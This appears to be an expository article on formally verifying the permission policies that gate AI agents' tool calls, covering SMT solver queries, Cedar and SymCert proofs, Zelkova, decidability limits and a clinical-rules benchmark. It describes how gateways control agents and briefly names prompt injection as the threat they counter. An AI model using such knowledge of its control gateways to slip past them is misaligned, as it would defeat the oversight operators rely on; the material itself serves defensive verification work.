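# Sound but incomplete policy verification for AI agents

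## Policies, actions and what "sound but incomplete" means

Policy verification for AI agents uses automated proof to establish, before an agent runs, what its permission rules allow on every possible input. An AI agent here is a language model connected to software tools, through which it can issue refunds, delete files, send mail or query a database. A policy is a set of formal rules that decides which of those actions may run. (In reinforcement learning, the same word means an agent's learned behaviour.) Verification checks whether the rules together have a property their owner cares about, such as never allowing a large refund without a person's approval. A checker is sound but incomplete when every policy it reports as verified has the property, but it fails to verify some policies that also have it.

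### How an agent acts and where the check sits

A language model on its own only produces text, so developers wrap it in a host program that lets it affect the outside world. In the arrangement described in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), the host shows the model a list of tool definitions, the model emits a structured call, and the host executes the call and returns the result, which may influence the model's next step. The paper defines a tool invocation as any model-mediated request that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or retrieve something, which includes harmless lookups as well as payments.

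When a customer asks for a refund on a broken kettle, the model might output a call to a refund tool with an order number and the amount 150. This output is the raw call. The money moves only when the host executes the call, so a policy check belongs before that step.

*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains why AWS, Amazon's cloud business, enforces policy between an agent and its tools. The model can reach the outside world only through the program that invokes the tools, so a control at that point works regardless of what the model produces. Instructions in the prompt are weaker because an attacker can plant contrary instructions in a message or document that the model reads (prompt injection). Checks inside each tool are stronger than prompt instructions, but they spread the rules over many programs, which makes them hard to audit.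 AWS's product therefore puts a gateway between the agent and its tools and blocks every call that no policy permits. The gateway helps only if every effect the agent can cause passes through it, a requirement that security engineers call complete mediation.

A raw call rarely contains enough information for a policy decision. For example, it may include an order number and the figure 150, but not what the order cost or whether a manager signed off. The adapter, which is code at the boundary, looks up the missing facts and turns the raw call into a modelled action. The action model, a typed description of everything the policy can refer to, defines that action's fields. Only some of the values come from the language model. In AWS's examples, the order quantity does, but the customer's tier comes from a login token that the language model cannot alter. Any proof about the policy is a proof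 about modelled actions, so it applies to real refunds only to the extent that the adapter fills in the fields correctly.

### A refund policy

Take a tool that issues refunds. Its modelled action has four fields: the amount, the price of the order, approved (yes or no) and gold customer (yes or no). The policy permits a refund if any of these rules holds:

- R1: amount ≤ 100 and amount ≤ price
- R2: approved and amount ≤ price
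- R3: gold and amount ≤ price

Otherwise it denies the refund. The policy's verdict is its decision on one modelled action. Here the verdicts are allow and deny; other policies add a third, such as asking a person. An evaluator must also return exactly one verdict on malformed and unforeseen actions, which takes more care than one might expect. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, also made denial the default for the open-source policy language behind AWS's gateway.

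A property is a statement that should hold of the policy on all inputs. The one that matters for refunds is that none above 100 runs without approval. Written out:

> For every action: if the policy allows it and amount > 100, then approved = yes.

A counterexample is a concrete input on which the property fails, and this policy has many. Suppose the amount is 150, the price is 200, gold is yes and approved is no. R1's condition fails because 150 exceeds 100, and R2's fails because the refund isn't approved, but R3's holds, so the refund goes out. Whoever wrote R3 presumably wanted to save good customers a wait and forgot the limit.

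A careful reader can spot this by eye in a policy with three rules, but it is harder in longer policies because a rule's effect depends on the other rules. In one of AWS's examples, the first rule permits refunds under $100 to gold customers and the second forbids refunds under $500 to gold and platinum customers. Each rule looks sensible alone, but in Cedar a prohibition overrides a permission, so the second rule blocks every refund the first permits.

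### Evaluating one call, verifying all of them

At run time the policy engine receives one action with every field filled in and quickly computes a verdict. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) measured a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 runs for a system that intercepts each tool call and evaluates it against a declarative policy before the call executes. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) place a monitor at the same point and also prove properties of its core in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant.

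Run-time evaluation enforces the policy as written, so even a bug-free engine will allow the unapproved refund of 150, because R3 permits it. Verification examines the policy itself. It leaves the four fields unknown and checks whether any combination of values makes the policy allow a refund above 100 with approved = no. This exposes the mistake before a customer runs into it, but doesn't block any refunds by itself. Offline analysis in Agenra likewise never authorises a live call.

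The vocabulary in this area is loose. Oracle uses "formal policy verification" for the run-time check of a proposed action, and adds that the term implies no proof about the AI system as a whole. It calls verification over all inputs "offline policy analysis". Both activities can use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula over numbers, strings, sets and similar types true, so the presence of a solver doesn't show which one a product performs. SMT solvers are the usual engine for verification over all inputs, but *FAVA* (2026) runs one at authorisation time on a candidate action, and the result covers only that action.

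Evaluation checks one action, whereas verification establishes a claim about every action. Speed doesn't reliably distinguish them. Cutler and colleagues needed 75.1 milliseconds on average to translate and solve a question about whole policies, the same order of magnitude as Uchibeke's figure for a single call, though the machines and tasks differ.

### Why testing cannot cover the inputs

Running the policy on every possible action would give the same assurance, but it would take too long. If the program stores the amount in 64 bits, the size of an integer in Cedar, the amount alone has 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 585,000 years. Adding the price as a second 64-bit number, along with the two yes/no fields, brings the number of distinct actions to 2¹³⁰, or about 1.4 × 10³⁹. Text fields, which most real tools have, increase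 it further.

In practice, people test samples, which would catch R3 almost at once. If a tester draws positive amounts and prices at random from the full range, about one test in eight has a gold customer, no approval and an amount within the price, and nearly all of those amounts exceed 100.

Testing can easily miss a narrow flaw. If a developer left in a debugging rule that permits any refund of exactly 7,777, a million amounts drawn at random from the 64-bit range would have about one chance in 18 trillion of including that amount. Experienced testers do better than chance by trying values at the edges of conditions, but only for conditions they have thought of. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which announces a verifier for policies in the Common Expression Language (CEL), warns that an AI system may write a policy that fits the existing tests but fails on inputs they miss.

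If R3 is deleted, the property holds, because R1 caps the amount at 100 and R2 requires approval. Every test will then pass. A failed test would refute the property, but confirming by testing that no bad refund remains would require running all 2¹³⁰ tests, which is impractical.

### Sound, complete and free of false alarms

A checker takes a policy and a property and returns one of three answers: "verified", "violated" with a counterexample, or "inconclusive", meaning that it has neither a proof nor a confirmed counterexample. Google's tool uses exactly these. Three different virtues are possible:

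- The checker is sound if, whenever it answers "verified", the property holds on every input in the model.
- It is complete if, whenever the property holds, it answers "verified".
- Its counterexamples are real if the policy, run on any input that the checker reports, does break the property.

Four crude checkers show how much these differ. The table gives their answers on the refund policy as written, where the property fails, and on the version without R3, where it holds.

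| Checker | With R3 | Without R3 | Sound | Complete | Counterexamples real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "inconclusive" | inconclusive | inconclusive | yes | no | yes (it reports none) |
| Always answers "verified" | verified, wrongly | verified | no | yes | yes (it reports none) |
| Runs a million random tests; answers "violated" if one fails, otherwise "inconclusive" | violated | inconclusive | yes | no | yes |
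| Answers "verified" if every rule demands approval; otherwise reports an unapproved refund of 150 to a gold customer on an order of 200 | violated | violated, wrongly | yes | no | no |

A checker that always returns "inconclusive" is sound but useless, because it never returns "verified" for any policy, right or wrong. Similarly, a policy that denies every action satisfies the refund property on every input. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that must deliver a report by mail, where rejecting every send is safe but fails the task. Soundness is therefore not very useful without some evidence of how often a checker returns "verified" for policies that satisfy the property.

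Random testing is a sound checker that produces real counterexamples, as long as its user doesn't report a policy as "verified" just because it passed a million tests.

The last checker raises a false alarm because it checks each rule's wording but ignores the limit in R1. Better tools can make a subtler mistake if their description of the inputs allows impossible ones. Cutler and colleagues give an example from Cedar, where groups can contain other groups but never in a circle, so the condition "team A is in team B and team B is in team A" is always false. If the translation for the solver leaves out the ban on circles, the solver can produce two teams that contain each other, and the analysis then reports a situation that could never occur in a real system.

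A tool with three possible answers can be sound, report only real counterexamples and still be incomplete. Google claims in its launch announcement that every "violated" answer from its verifier is a real, reproducible bug, and that the tool answers "inconclusive" if a suspected violation depends on a custom function it cannot translate. A user would want a proof or an independent test before relying on that claim.

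Much of the literature on Cedar uses "complete" to mean that every counterexample a checker reports is real. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* defines completeness as the absence of false positives. The completeness theorem for *SymCert*, a framework for building proven-correct analyses of Cedar policies (Torlak, 2026), likewise states that any counterexample the analysis returns is a well-formed input on which the policy misbehaves. This usage nearly coincides with the stricter one, under which every good policy is verified, when a checker always returns either "verified" or a counterexample. If the property holds, no real counterexample exists, so a checker that reports only real ones must answer "verified". Torlak's analyses have this two-answer form, assuming the solver is correct. If a tool can also answer "inconclusive", it may be "complete" in the Cedar sense and still leave any number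 of good policies undecided. Torlak describes the encoding in Zelkova, the older AWS analyser for cloud access rules, as sound but not complete. On her definition, this means that the encoding can produce false alarms, whereas on the stricter definition it would mean only that some good policies may not be verified.

*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) checks an agent's plans with sound but incomplete inference rules, which never assert a false implication but may fail to derive a true one. The paper treats the resulting extra queries and rejected plans as a loss of efficiency but not of correctness. This is right for policies only if someone treats an inconclusive result as a refusal, because a team that deploys the policy anyway has no guarantee from the checker.

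### Why no checker can have everything

No checker can be sound, complete and certain to finish if policies may be written in any programming language. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning one that is true of some programs and false of others.

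The refund property shows why. For any program P, we can write a policy that runs P and then permits every refund. If P runs forever, the policy never permits anything and the property holds, but if P stops, the policy permits an unapproved refund of 150 and the property fails. We could therefore use a checker that was always right and always finished to determine whether any given program stops. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable in 1936.

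Finding a counterexample is easier than proving that none exists. A search that runs the policy on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, will eventually find a counterexample if there is one. If there is none, the search runs forever, and its progress never shows whether a counterexample is still to come. A designer who allows arbitrary programs must therefore give up soundness, completeness or guaranteed termination.

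The other option is to restrict the programs. Rice's theorem applies to languages that can express any computation, and a policy language doesn't have to be one of them. The refund policy consists of comparisons joined by "and" and "or", so it has no loop that could contain P. AWS says it chose Cedar over a general language such as Python partly because Cedar excludes loops that could run forever and operations that change stored state. Cutler and colleagues report that these restrictions let them translate Cedar policies into formulas that solvers can in principle always decide, and that the translation is sound and complete. Their 2024 proof was on paper, but Torlak has since used Lean to machine-check the soundness and completeness of five analyses. This check still assumes that the solver is correct.

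The restriction limits what policies can express. A Cedar policy keeps no record of earlier refunds, so to enforce a limit of three refunds per customer per day, the application has to supply the running count as an additional fact. A restricted language also doesn't guarantee that a verifier will reach an answer. CEL, like Cedar, is deliberately too limited to express arbitrary programs, but Google's verifier for it still needs "inconclusive" as a possible result.

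## How one solver query covers every input

To prove that the refund policy never allows a large refund without approval, a verifier uses a solver to search for an unapproved large refund that the policy allows. If the solver proves that none exists, it has covered all 2¹³⁰ actions without listing any of them.

### Building the query

The verifier first makes the inputs symbolic. It declares amount and price as unknown 64-bit numbers, and approved and gold as unknown truth values, instead of using specific values such as 150 and "yes".

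It then compiles the policy into a formula that is true for exactly the actions the policy allows. For rules made of comparisons, "and" and "or", this is little more than copying them out:

> allowed = (amount ≤ 100 and amount ≤ price) or (approved and amount ≤ price) or (gold and amount ≤ price)

The verifier also needs the opposite of the property. The property fails only if the policy allows the refund, the amount exceeds 100 and approval is missing. Joining those three conditions gives the query:

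> allowed and amount > 100 and not approved

If any values make this formula true, the solver returns "satisfiable" and a set of such values, which is a counterexample. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no action breaks the property, and the verifier can report the policy as verified.

An SMT solver doesn't try the values in turn. Roughly speaking, one part of it treats each comparison as a statement that is simply true or false and looks for a combination that satisfies the formula, while another part checks whether actual numbers fit that combination. In the refund query, "amount > 100" makes R1 fail and "not approved" makes R2 fail. Only R3 is left, so gold must be true and the amount can't exceed the price. It remains to find an amount above 100 and a price at least as large, and the solver might return:

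> amount = 101, price = 101, gold = yes, approved = no

Other solutions are equally valid, and the solver could return one with a refund of five million. Running the policy on the counterexample confirms that it is real and that R3 is the rule at fault.

Suppose the policy's author now adds the missing limit:

> R3: gold and amount ≤ price and (amount ≤ 100 or approved)

The query still asks for an allowed refund above 100 without approval, so at least one rule would have to permit it:

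- R1 requires amount ≤ 100, which contradicts amount > 100.
- R2 requires approval, which contradicts "not approved".
- R3 requires either amount ≤ 100 or approval, and the query excludes both.

The query is therefore unsatisfiable, so the property holds. None of these steps depends on a particular amount or price, so three lines of reasoning cover all 2¹³⁰ cases.

The repaired R3 is also redundant. Any refund it permits is either at most 100, which R1 already permits, or approved, which R2 already permits. The proof doesn't show this because the property covers only refunds that must not happen. A policy author who wants to spare good customers a wait needs a different rule, perhaps a higher limit for gold customers, and a different property to match.

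Google's verifier for CEL follows the same steps with a solver called Z3. In one example, an engineer assumes that every request uses either a port above 1024 or a port of 80 or below, and the solver returns port 81 as a counterexample. In another, a policy that decides which software workloads may run should admit only those with approval or an administrator's backing, but its first rule admits any privileged workload into production. The solver returns a privileged production workload with no approval and an empty list of user groups, so the unknowns can be lists as well as numbers.

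Whoever writes a CEL policy states such a property as assumptions ("no approval", "not an administrator") and an assertion ("the result is false"). Assumptions are risky because they narrow the search. If two of them contradict each other, no input satisfies both, and the query is unsatisfiable whatever the policy does.

### When the input includes a database

The refund policy needs only four values, but Cedar policies also refer to entities, which are named objects such as users, courses and groups. The application keeps them in an entity store, along with their attributes and the group hierarchy. The verdict on a request can change when someone joins a group, so the store is part of the input and a proof has to cover every store the application might supply.

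Torlak illustrates SymCert with an online learning platform whose one policy permits any user to take a course, provided that the course belongs to the computer science category and has level "100". The analysis she applies to it, denies-all, checks whether a policy refuses every request. A policy that refuses everything would pass the refund check too, so this is a sensible companion to it. The negated property is that the policy allows some request, which makes the query:

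> the course belongs to computer science, and the course's level is "100"

Here "satisfiable" is good news, because it means that the policy permits someone to do something.

The course, like the amount, is an unknown. The compiler that Cutler and colleagues designed represents the unknown store with unknown functions. One function maps any course to its attributes, and another maps any course to its ancestors, all the categories that contain it directly or indirectly. The solver can fill in these functions in any way that satisfies the formula. Cedar's other types have close counterparts in the solver's language. An integer becomes a 64-bit vector, and an entity becomes a record that holds its name.

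A schema lists the entity types and which types of user can perform which actions on which types of resource. The compiler builds a separate set of unknowns for each combination of user type, action and resource type, so checking a whole policy takes one query per combination. Torlak's example applications have between 1 and 13 combinations. For AI agents, AWS generates the schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools.

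#### Errors

Evaluating a Cedar policy can fail. The type checker catches many mistakes, but it can't rule out an addition whose result is too large for 64 bits. For example, a rule might permit a refund when amount + fee ≤ 100. In plain 64-bit arithmetic, adding a fee of 1 to the largest possible amount gives a huge negative number, so the rule would permit the refund. Cedar's evaluator raises an error instead, so a formula that used plain arithmetic would describe a different policy.

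The compiler avoids this by giving every expression an option value, which is either "some" followed by the result or "none" if evaluation fails. An error inside an expression passes outward, so the comparison above also becomes "none". The formula for the whole policy set is true when at least one permitting rule and no forbidding rule evaluates to "some true". *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the same behaviour at run time, where Cedar ignores any rule that fails to evaluate. If the formula treated a failed prohibition as still in force, a proof that no bad action gets through could be wrong. Torlak writes that error handling caused subtle bugs during development, which the proofs revealed.

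#### Groups that contain themselves

Cedar bans circles of groups and requires that whatever contains a group also contains the group's members. Cutler and colleagues found that encoding these rules directly, as two statements that begin "for every entity", makes the problem undecidable. Solvers time out on such statements or return "unknown".

Their alternative relies on one policy being able to look at only a few entities. The compiler collects every part of the policy that could refer to an entity, such as the user, the resource, a group the policy names, or an attribute that holds an entity. It then states the two rules only for the entities in this collection, which is called the policy's footprint.

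The footprint of the earlier condition "team A is in team B and team B is in team A" is just the two teams. If A is in B, then everything that contains B also contains A. The condition also puts B in A, so A would have to contain itself, which the ban on circles rules out. The solver now correctly returns "unsatisfiable", and the compiler needed no statement about any other team.

#### From the solver's solution to a counterexample

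Leaving the other entities unconstrained causes problems when the query is satisfiable. For the learning platform, the solver returns a course named "Lean 101" with level "100" and a function that gives every category the single ancestor "All". That works for the computer science category, but it also makes "All" its own ancestor. The functions also describe infinitely many possible courses and categories, whereas a real store is finite.

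SymCert therefore repairs the solution. It keeps the ancestors that the solver assigned to the entities the footprint refers to, here Lean 101 and the computer science category. It gives every other entity an empty set of ancestors, which removes the circle at "All". Evaluating the policy never uses the removed ancestors, so the verdict stays the same.

SymCert can cut the solution down to a finite store because solvers describe a function as a short table of values plus a default for everything else. It collects the entities that appear in the policy, the request and these tables, and writes only those into the store. The result is an ordinary Cedar input that anyone can run the policy on. In it, a user called Alice asks to take Lean 101, a level-100 course in computer science, which is part of "All". According to Torlak, the earlier work by Cutler and colleagues had no such step, which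 made it impossible to prove an analysis complete.

### What the proofs establish

Torlak proves two theorems about the denies-all analysis in Lean:

- **Soundness:** if the analysis reports a proof, the policies deny every well-formed input that fits the schema.
- **Completeness:** if it reports a counterexample, that counterexample is a well-formed input that fits the schema, and the policies allow it.

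Both theorems assume that the solver is correct. An input is well-formed if its store defines every entity mentioned in the policies, the request or the store, and if its hierarchy satisfies the two containment rules. According to Cedar's documentation, the compiler also expects policies that have passed Cedar's type checker.

The condition on missing entities is easy to overlook. Torlak explains that without it, a store with gaps could violate nearly any interesting property, because evaluation fails when a policy refers to a missing entity. If an application doesn't load a group that a policy names, the theorem no longer applies.

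The assumption that the solver is correct matters more when it answers "unsatisfiable", because that answer comes with no counterexample to test. If the solver wrongly answers "satisfiable", running the policy on its counterexample will expose the mistake. AWS describes the solver as constructing a mathematical proof when it confirms a property, but SymCert uses the solver's answer without checking it.

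The theorems depend on the translation being correct, which Cedar's documentation splits into two requirements. The formula must be an over-approximation, which includes every outcome that evaluating the policy could produce, because the solver could miss a violation if one were left out. It must also exclude outcomes that evaluation could never produce, since those would cause false alarms.

To prove that the translation is correct, Torlak first tried to reason about evaluation, compilation and the solver's values all at once. This took about 8,000 lines for part of the language, and the proof was fragile and could not be reused for other components. She then split the claim into two parts. The first is that filling in values after compiling gives the same result as filling them in before. The second is that when all the values are filled in before compiling, the compiler produces the evaluator's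 answer. For the refund policy, compiling with an unknown amount and then substituting 150 gives the same result as compiling with 150, which is the verdict the policy engine would return. Given these two facts, the Lean proof of the original claim takes four lines.

SymCert as a whole still took 663 hours, with 158 spent on 2,239 lines of executable definitions and 505 on 21,747 lines of proofs. A quarter of the definitions, the 566 lines that deal with the solver, have no proof. Each new language feature also needs its own proofs. Adding dates and durations took 8 days and 2,537 lines, while adding a restricted kind of entity took minutes.

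AWS runs a Rust port of the Lean analyses in production, and its developers compare the two versions every day on random inputs. The theorems cover only the Lean version, so testing is the only evidence that their guarantees also hold for the service customers use.

### Five analyses and their cost

New analyses take little work once the translation is proved. Torlak took 39 lines and under an hour to define all five analyses that the AWS service needed, and another 7 hours to prove them sound and complete. In the table, C and D stand for sets of policies.

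| Analysis | What a proof establishes | What a counterexample is |
|---|---|---|
| Denies all | C denies every input | an input that C allows |
| Allows all | C allows every input | an input that C denies |
| Implies | D allows everything that C allows | an input that C allows and D denies |
| Equivalent | C and D allow the same inputs | an input on which C and D differ |
| Disjoint | C and D never both allow an input | an input that both allow |

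AWS gives examples of mistakes that the two simplest analyses catch in an agent's policies. One rule permits refunds only to customers whose tier is both gold and platinum, so no customer can get a refund under it. Another permits bulk discounts when the quantity is at least 100 or below 100, so it allows the discount for any quantity. AWS runs such checks whenever an AWS customer attaches policies to a gateway, and rejects the policies if they fail.

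The refund property isn't in the table, but disjointness can express it. The owner writes a second policy, D, that permits exactly the refunds that must never happen, those above 100 without approval. The original refund policy and D both allow the refund of 101 to a gold customer, so the analysis reports that refund. After the repair, the two policies have no allowed refunds in common, and the analysis reports a proof.

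An "implies" query with R3 alone as C and R1 and R2 together as D can show that the repaired R3 is redundant. A tool that compared only single rules would miss this, because R1 doesn't cover approved refunds above 100 and R2 doesn't cover small refunds without approval.

Other checks apply to a single policy. For example, version 4.11.1 of Cedar's command-line tool can check that a policy never produces a run-time error, and Cedar's documentation includes soundness and completeness results for that check too.

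Torlak measured speed on eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. For each one, a demonstration tool checked whether any policy always allows or always denies, and whether any policy implies or equals another. On a laptop-class processor, the median time to solve a query was at most 37 milliseconds in every application. In four applications the median rounded to zero, probably because the compiler simplifies formulas as it builds them and often leaves the solver little to do. The 1,527 queries took about 23 seconds in total. In three applications, the tool found possible authoring mistakes, where one rule made another redundant or left it without effect.

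These examples are small, with 2 to 15 policies each, and the medians don't show how long the slowest queries take. Still, the results suggest that a team could run such checks on every edit to a policy of ordinary size.

### Against tests, language models and physicians

None of this shows whether a solver finds more mistakes than the methods people already use. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) tries to measure that for clinical rules. It is a preprint by employees of Waymark, which provides free medical and social services to Medicaid patients, and has not been peer reviewed.

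The preprint introduces CIV-Bench, a collection of 832 formal rule sets and state machines, each with a safety property. A rule set makes one decision, such as which drugs to recommend, and its property might be that it never recommends two drugs that are dangerous together. A state machine follows a patient over several visits, and its property might be that a documented need, such as housing, stays on record until someone resolves it. The property fails on 612 of the 832 items and holds on 220.

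The correct answers were determined without a solver, by running every possible input through each rule set and exploring every reachable state of each state machine. Each violation was also confirmed by running the rules on a concrete input or sequence of events that causes it.

Their verifier uses Z3 and builds its queries as described above. For state machines, it also has to unroll the steps from one visit to the next. They compared it with 1,000 random tests per item and with two language-model judges, GPT-5.5, a frontier model from OpenAI, and Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Each judge read the rules and the property, gave a verdict, and supplied a counterexample if it found a violation.

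| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Mean time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver verification | 612 | 0 | 3 ms |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 0 | 4 ms |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 | 0 | 5.9 s |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 602 | 11 | 30.2 s |

Three physicians reviewed 30 of the items, 20 of which had violations. By majority vote, they found 16 of the violations and raised one false alarm, though they often disagreed. On the same items, the solver and the language-model judge found all 20 violations, and random testing found 18.

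Random tests and physicians both did worse when a violation required many conditions to coincide. Random testing found every violation that needed up to four conditions or visits, but only 36% of those that needed twelve. The physicians found one of the four violations that needed six. For comparison, if twelve independent yes/no conditions must all hold, one random input in 4,096 triggers the violation, and 1,000 draws find it about 22% of the time.

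The authors predicted that the solver would find more violations than the language models, but it did not find more than GPT-5.5. They argue that the real difference is the kind of evidence each provides. If the translation and the solver are correct, an "unsatisfiable" result is a proof that covers every input. GPT-5.5's verdicts are usually right, but nothing guarantees the next one. That distinction is fair, but the solver's guarantee also depends on the verifier's code. During the study, the authors discovered that their verifier had briefly returned "holds" whenever the solver timed out. They caught the error by comparing its answers with independently established ones, which a team checking its own policies usually won't have.

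CIV-Bench also can't show the solver's main advantage, which is verifying policies with too many inputs to search exhaustively, such as the refund policy with its 2¹³⁰ actions. The benchmark's right answers come from exhaustive search, which is possible only because every item is small. On these items, running every input would have found every violation and proved the rest safe without a solver. Even random testing could have done better with more draws, since a million at the same speed would take about 4 seconds, less than GPT-5.5 needed.

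The verifier also receives every item as formal rules over yes/no values, short lists of options and bounded whole numbers. The authors generated most of the rules themselves, and a physician among them wrote the properties. To test the method on rules they had not devised, they encoded parts of three published guidelines, proved that each encoding met a safety property, and then introduced a plausible mistake into each. When they left one blood test out of the rules for infants with fever, the solver produced the case of a 22-day-old with a dangerous result whom the rules would send home. It also found the other two mistakes. But the authors had already written the property that exposed each mistake. Someone who misread the guideline could easily make the same error in both the rules and the property, and the solver would then report a proof despite the error.

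## Why a sound checker sometimes cannot decide

The refund policy contains only yes/no values and comparisons between 64-bit numbers, so a solver with enough time can decide any query about it. Policies for other tools also match text, multiply prices by quantities, call outside functions or rely on classifiers. Any of these can make a sound checker return "inconclusive". *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), an AWS guide for start-ups, says that a sound system may answer "I cannot determine this" instead of guessing. The policy owner's options for dealing with an inconclusive answer depend on its cause.

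### Which conditions a solver can always settle

A solver handles each type of value, such as numbers, text or sets, using a group of rules called a theory. A theory is decidable if some algorithm finishes with the right answer for every formula in it. A small change to a condition can move a query out of a decidable theory.

| Condition | Theory | Decidable |
|---|---|---|
| amount + fee ≤ 2 × price, for whole numbers of any size | linear integer arithmetic | yes |
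| the same condition on 64-bit numbers | bit-vectors | yes |
| two orders have the same owner | uninterpreted functions | yes |
| the path matches reports/* | strings with fixed patterns | yes |
| quantity × unit price ≤ 100, for whole numbers of any size | nonlinear integer arithmetic | no |
| the number after "total:" in a message is at most 100 | strings with splitting, lengths and conversion to numbers | no |
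| every group that contains a recipient has an owner who is an employee | quantifiers over unknown functions | no |

The only constraint a solver places on an uninterpreted function is that equal inputs give equal outputs. Here, the function would map each order to its owner.

Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that linear arithmetic, which allows sums and multiples by constants, is decidable. But no solver can settle every query that contains products of unknown integers, because in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution.

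Limiting the numbers to 64 bits makes the problem decidable because only finitely many cases remain, but queries can still be slow. A solver typically turns each bit into a yes/no unknown and the arithmetic into a circuit. Adding two 64-bit numbers takes a few hundred logical operations, while multiplying them takes thousands. A rule that applies only when quantity × unit price equals some large constant effectively makes the solver factor that constant.

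Sometimes the policy's author can rewrite a condition to keep it in linear arithmetic. In a mortgage rule from Buliani and colleagues, a loan isn't conventional if the down payment is less than 20% of the purchase price. For $30,000 down on a $350,000 house, the solver only has to divide one known number by another, which gives 8.57%. In a query about all mortgages, both numbers are unknown, so the division makes the formula nonlinear. Writing the condition as 5 × down payment < price makes it linear again, and the meaning is the same as long as the price is positive.

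Similarly, comparing a string with a constant or a fixed pattern is manageable, and Cedar offers few other string operations. The theory becomes undecidable once a policy can join strings, take their lengths and convert parts of them to numbers. A policy can easily need these operations when a shell tool takes a whole command as one string, because the policy must split the string to find the file name. If the adapter supplies the file name as a separate field, the policy doesn't need them.

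Quantifiers are phrases such as "for every" and "there exists". Presburger showed that linear arithmetic with quantifiers is decidable, but adding uninterpreted functions makes it undecidable. Cedar's formulas use bit-vectors, strings, sets, records and uninterpreted functions of one argument. Torlak explains that limiting the group rules to a policy's footprint keeps quantifiers out of these formulas. Similarly, if the action model for a mail tool limits a message to ten recipients, the rule "every recipient is an employee" becomes ten conditions without quantifiers.

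For undecidable theories, solvers use methods that work on many formulas but not all. When those methods fail, the solver returns "unknown" or runs until someone stops it, and the checker should report "inconclusive" in both cases. If the solver does find a solution, running the policy on it shows whether the violation is real.

### Zelkova and patterns in text

Access rules in Amazon's cloud rely heavily on text patterns. One rule may cover every file whose name starts with "reports/". In 2018, John Backes and colleagues at AWS described Zelkova, an analyser for these rules. Zelkova underlies IAM Access Analyzer, which determines who can reach a resource, and S3 Block Public Access, which checks whether a storage bucket is open to the internet. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) lists both among the services that use automated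 reasoning.

Zelkova translates each policy into a formula over strings, regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings) and bit-vectors. In AWS's rules, an asterisk matches any run of characters and a question mark matches any single character. Both have direct equivalents in regular expressions.

Suppose an agent's file tool may read any path that matches reports/*, and its owner wants to be sure that it never reads a path ending in ".key". The query is:

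> path matches reports/* and path matches *.key

The solver can cover infinitely many paths by treating each pattern as a small machine that reads a path one character at a time and tracks how much of the pattern it has matched. Each machine has finitely many states, so the pair has finitely many combined states. The solver searches these for one in which both machines accept, and finds one reached by the path "reports/.key". If the owner then forbids *.key, no combined state satisfies the new query, so the property holds for paths of every length.

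The number of combined states can grow quickly. Ten patterns with 20 states each have 20¹⁰ combinations, about 10 trillion. Solvers avoid exploring most of them, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Zelkova can therefore run out of time even on decidable queries.

Torlak calls Zelkova's encoding sound but not complete, which in her usage means that it can raise false alarms. Such an encoding does so when its formula treats linked facts as independent. For example, suppose a policy lets account 1234 read a bucket only if the account belongs to a partner's organisation, but the account actually belongs to the bucket owner's organisation. If the formula represents the account and the organisation as two unrelated strings, the solver can combine 1234 with the partner and report access that no real request could obtain. But if no combination of strings gains access, no real request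 does either.

### When the checker approximates

Some checkers approximate on purpose. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, runs a program on descriptions of sets of values rather than on individual values. A simple description gives one interval for each variable.

Take a refund rule with the single guard "amount ≤ price", where the amount lies in [0, 500] and the price in [1, 500]. The property is that an allowed refund never exceeds the price. It is plainly true, because the guard requires exactly that. An interval analysis goes as follows:

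1. It starts with amount in [0, 500] and price in [1, 500].
2. It applies the guard. The amount can't exceed the highest possible price, which is 500, and the price can't be below the lowest possible amount, which is 0. Neither interval shrinks.
3. It compares the intervals with the property. They still allow an amount of 500 with a price of 1, so the analysis can't prove the property.

If the values are whole numbers, the two intervals contain 250,500 pairs, but only 125,750 of them pass the guard. On a graph, the passing pairs roughly fill a triangle, but two separate intervals can only describe a rectangle. The rectangle is therefore an over-approximation, and nearly half of its pairs are impossible.

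The policy returns a denial for amount 500 and price 1, so that pair isn't a counterexample. An analyser that reported it as a violation would raise a false alarm. An analyser that first ran the policy on the pair would return "inconclusive", because ruling out one pair doesn't show that the others are harmless.

A solver that relates the two variables proves the property immediately, because its query, "amount ≤ price and amount > price", is a contradiction. A richer abstract interpretation can prove it too if it also records an upper limit on the difference between each ordered pair of variables. After the guard, amount − price is at most 0. This method requires more bookkeeping, since 100 variables have 9,900 such differences.

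Intervals are good enough for other properties, such as "no refund exceeds 500". Abstract interpretation can also guarantee termination on programs with loops, which exact methods cannot. Astrée, an analyser of this kind, proved in 2003 that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors. Most policies have no loops, so an exact query is usually practical and a separate interval analysis adds little. Interval analysis is more useful for the functions that a policy calls, which developers often write in a general programming language.

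### Functions without a definition

Applications can add their own functions to CEL, and Google's verifier may have no translation for them. Suppose a developer adds this rule to the refund policy:

> R4: trusted(customer) and amount ≤ price

Here "trusted" looks the customer up in a fraud-detection system. The verifier can treat it as an uninterpreted function, which lets the solver choose any answer for any customer. What it can then conclude depends on the rest of the policy:

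- **Inconclusive.** The policy consists of R1, R2 and R4. The solver makes "trusted" return yes for some customer and finds an unapproved refund of 150. If the real function returns no for everyone, that refund can never happen.
- **Verified.** R4 also requires amount ≤ 100. The property now holds whatever "trusted" returns.
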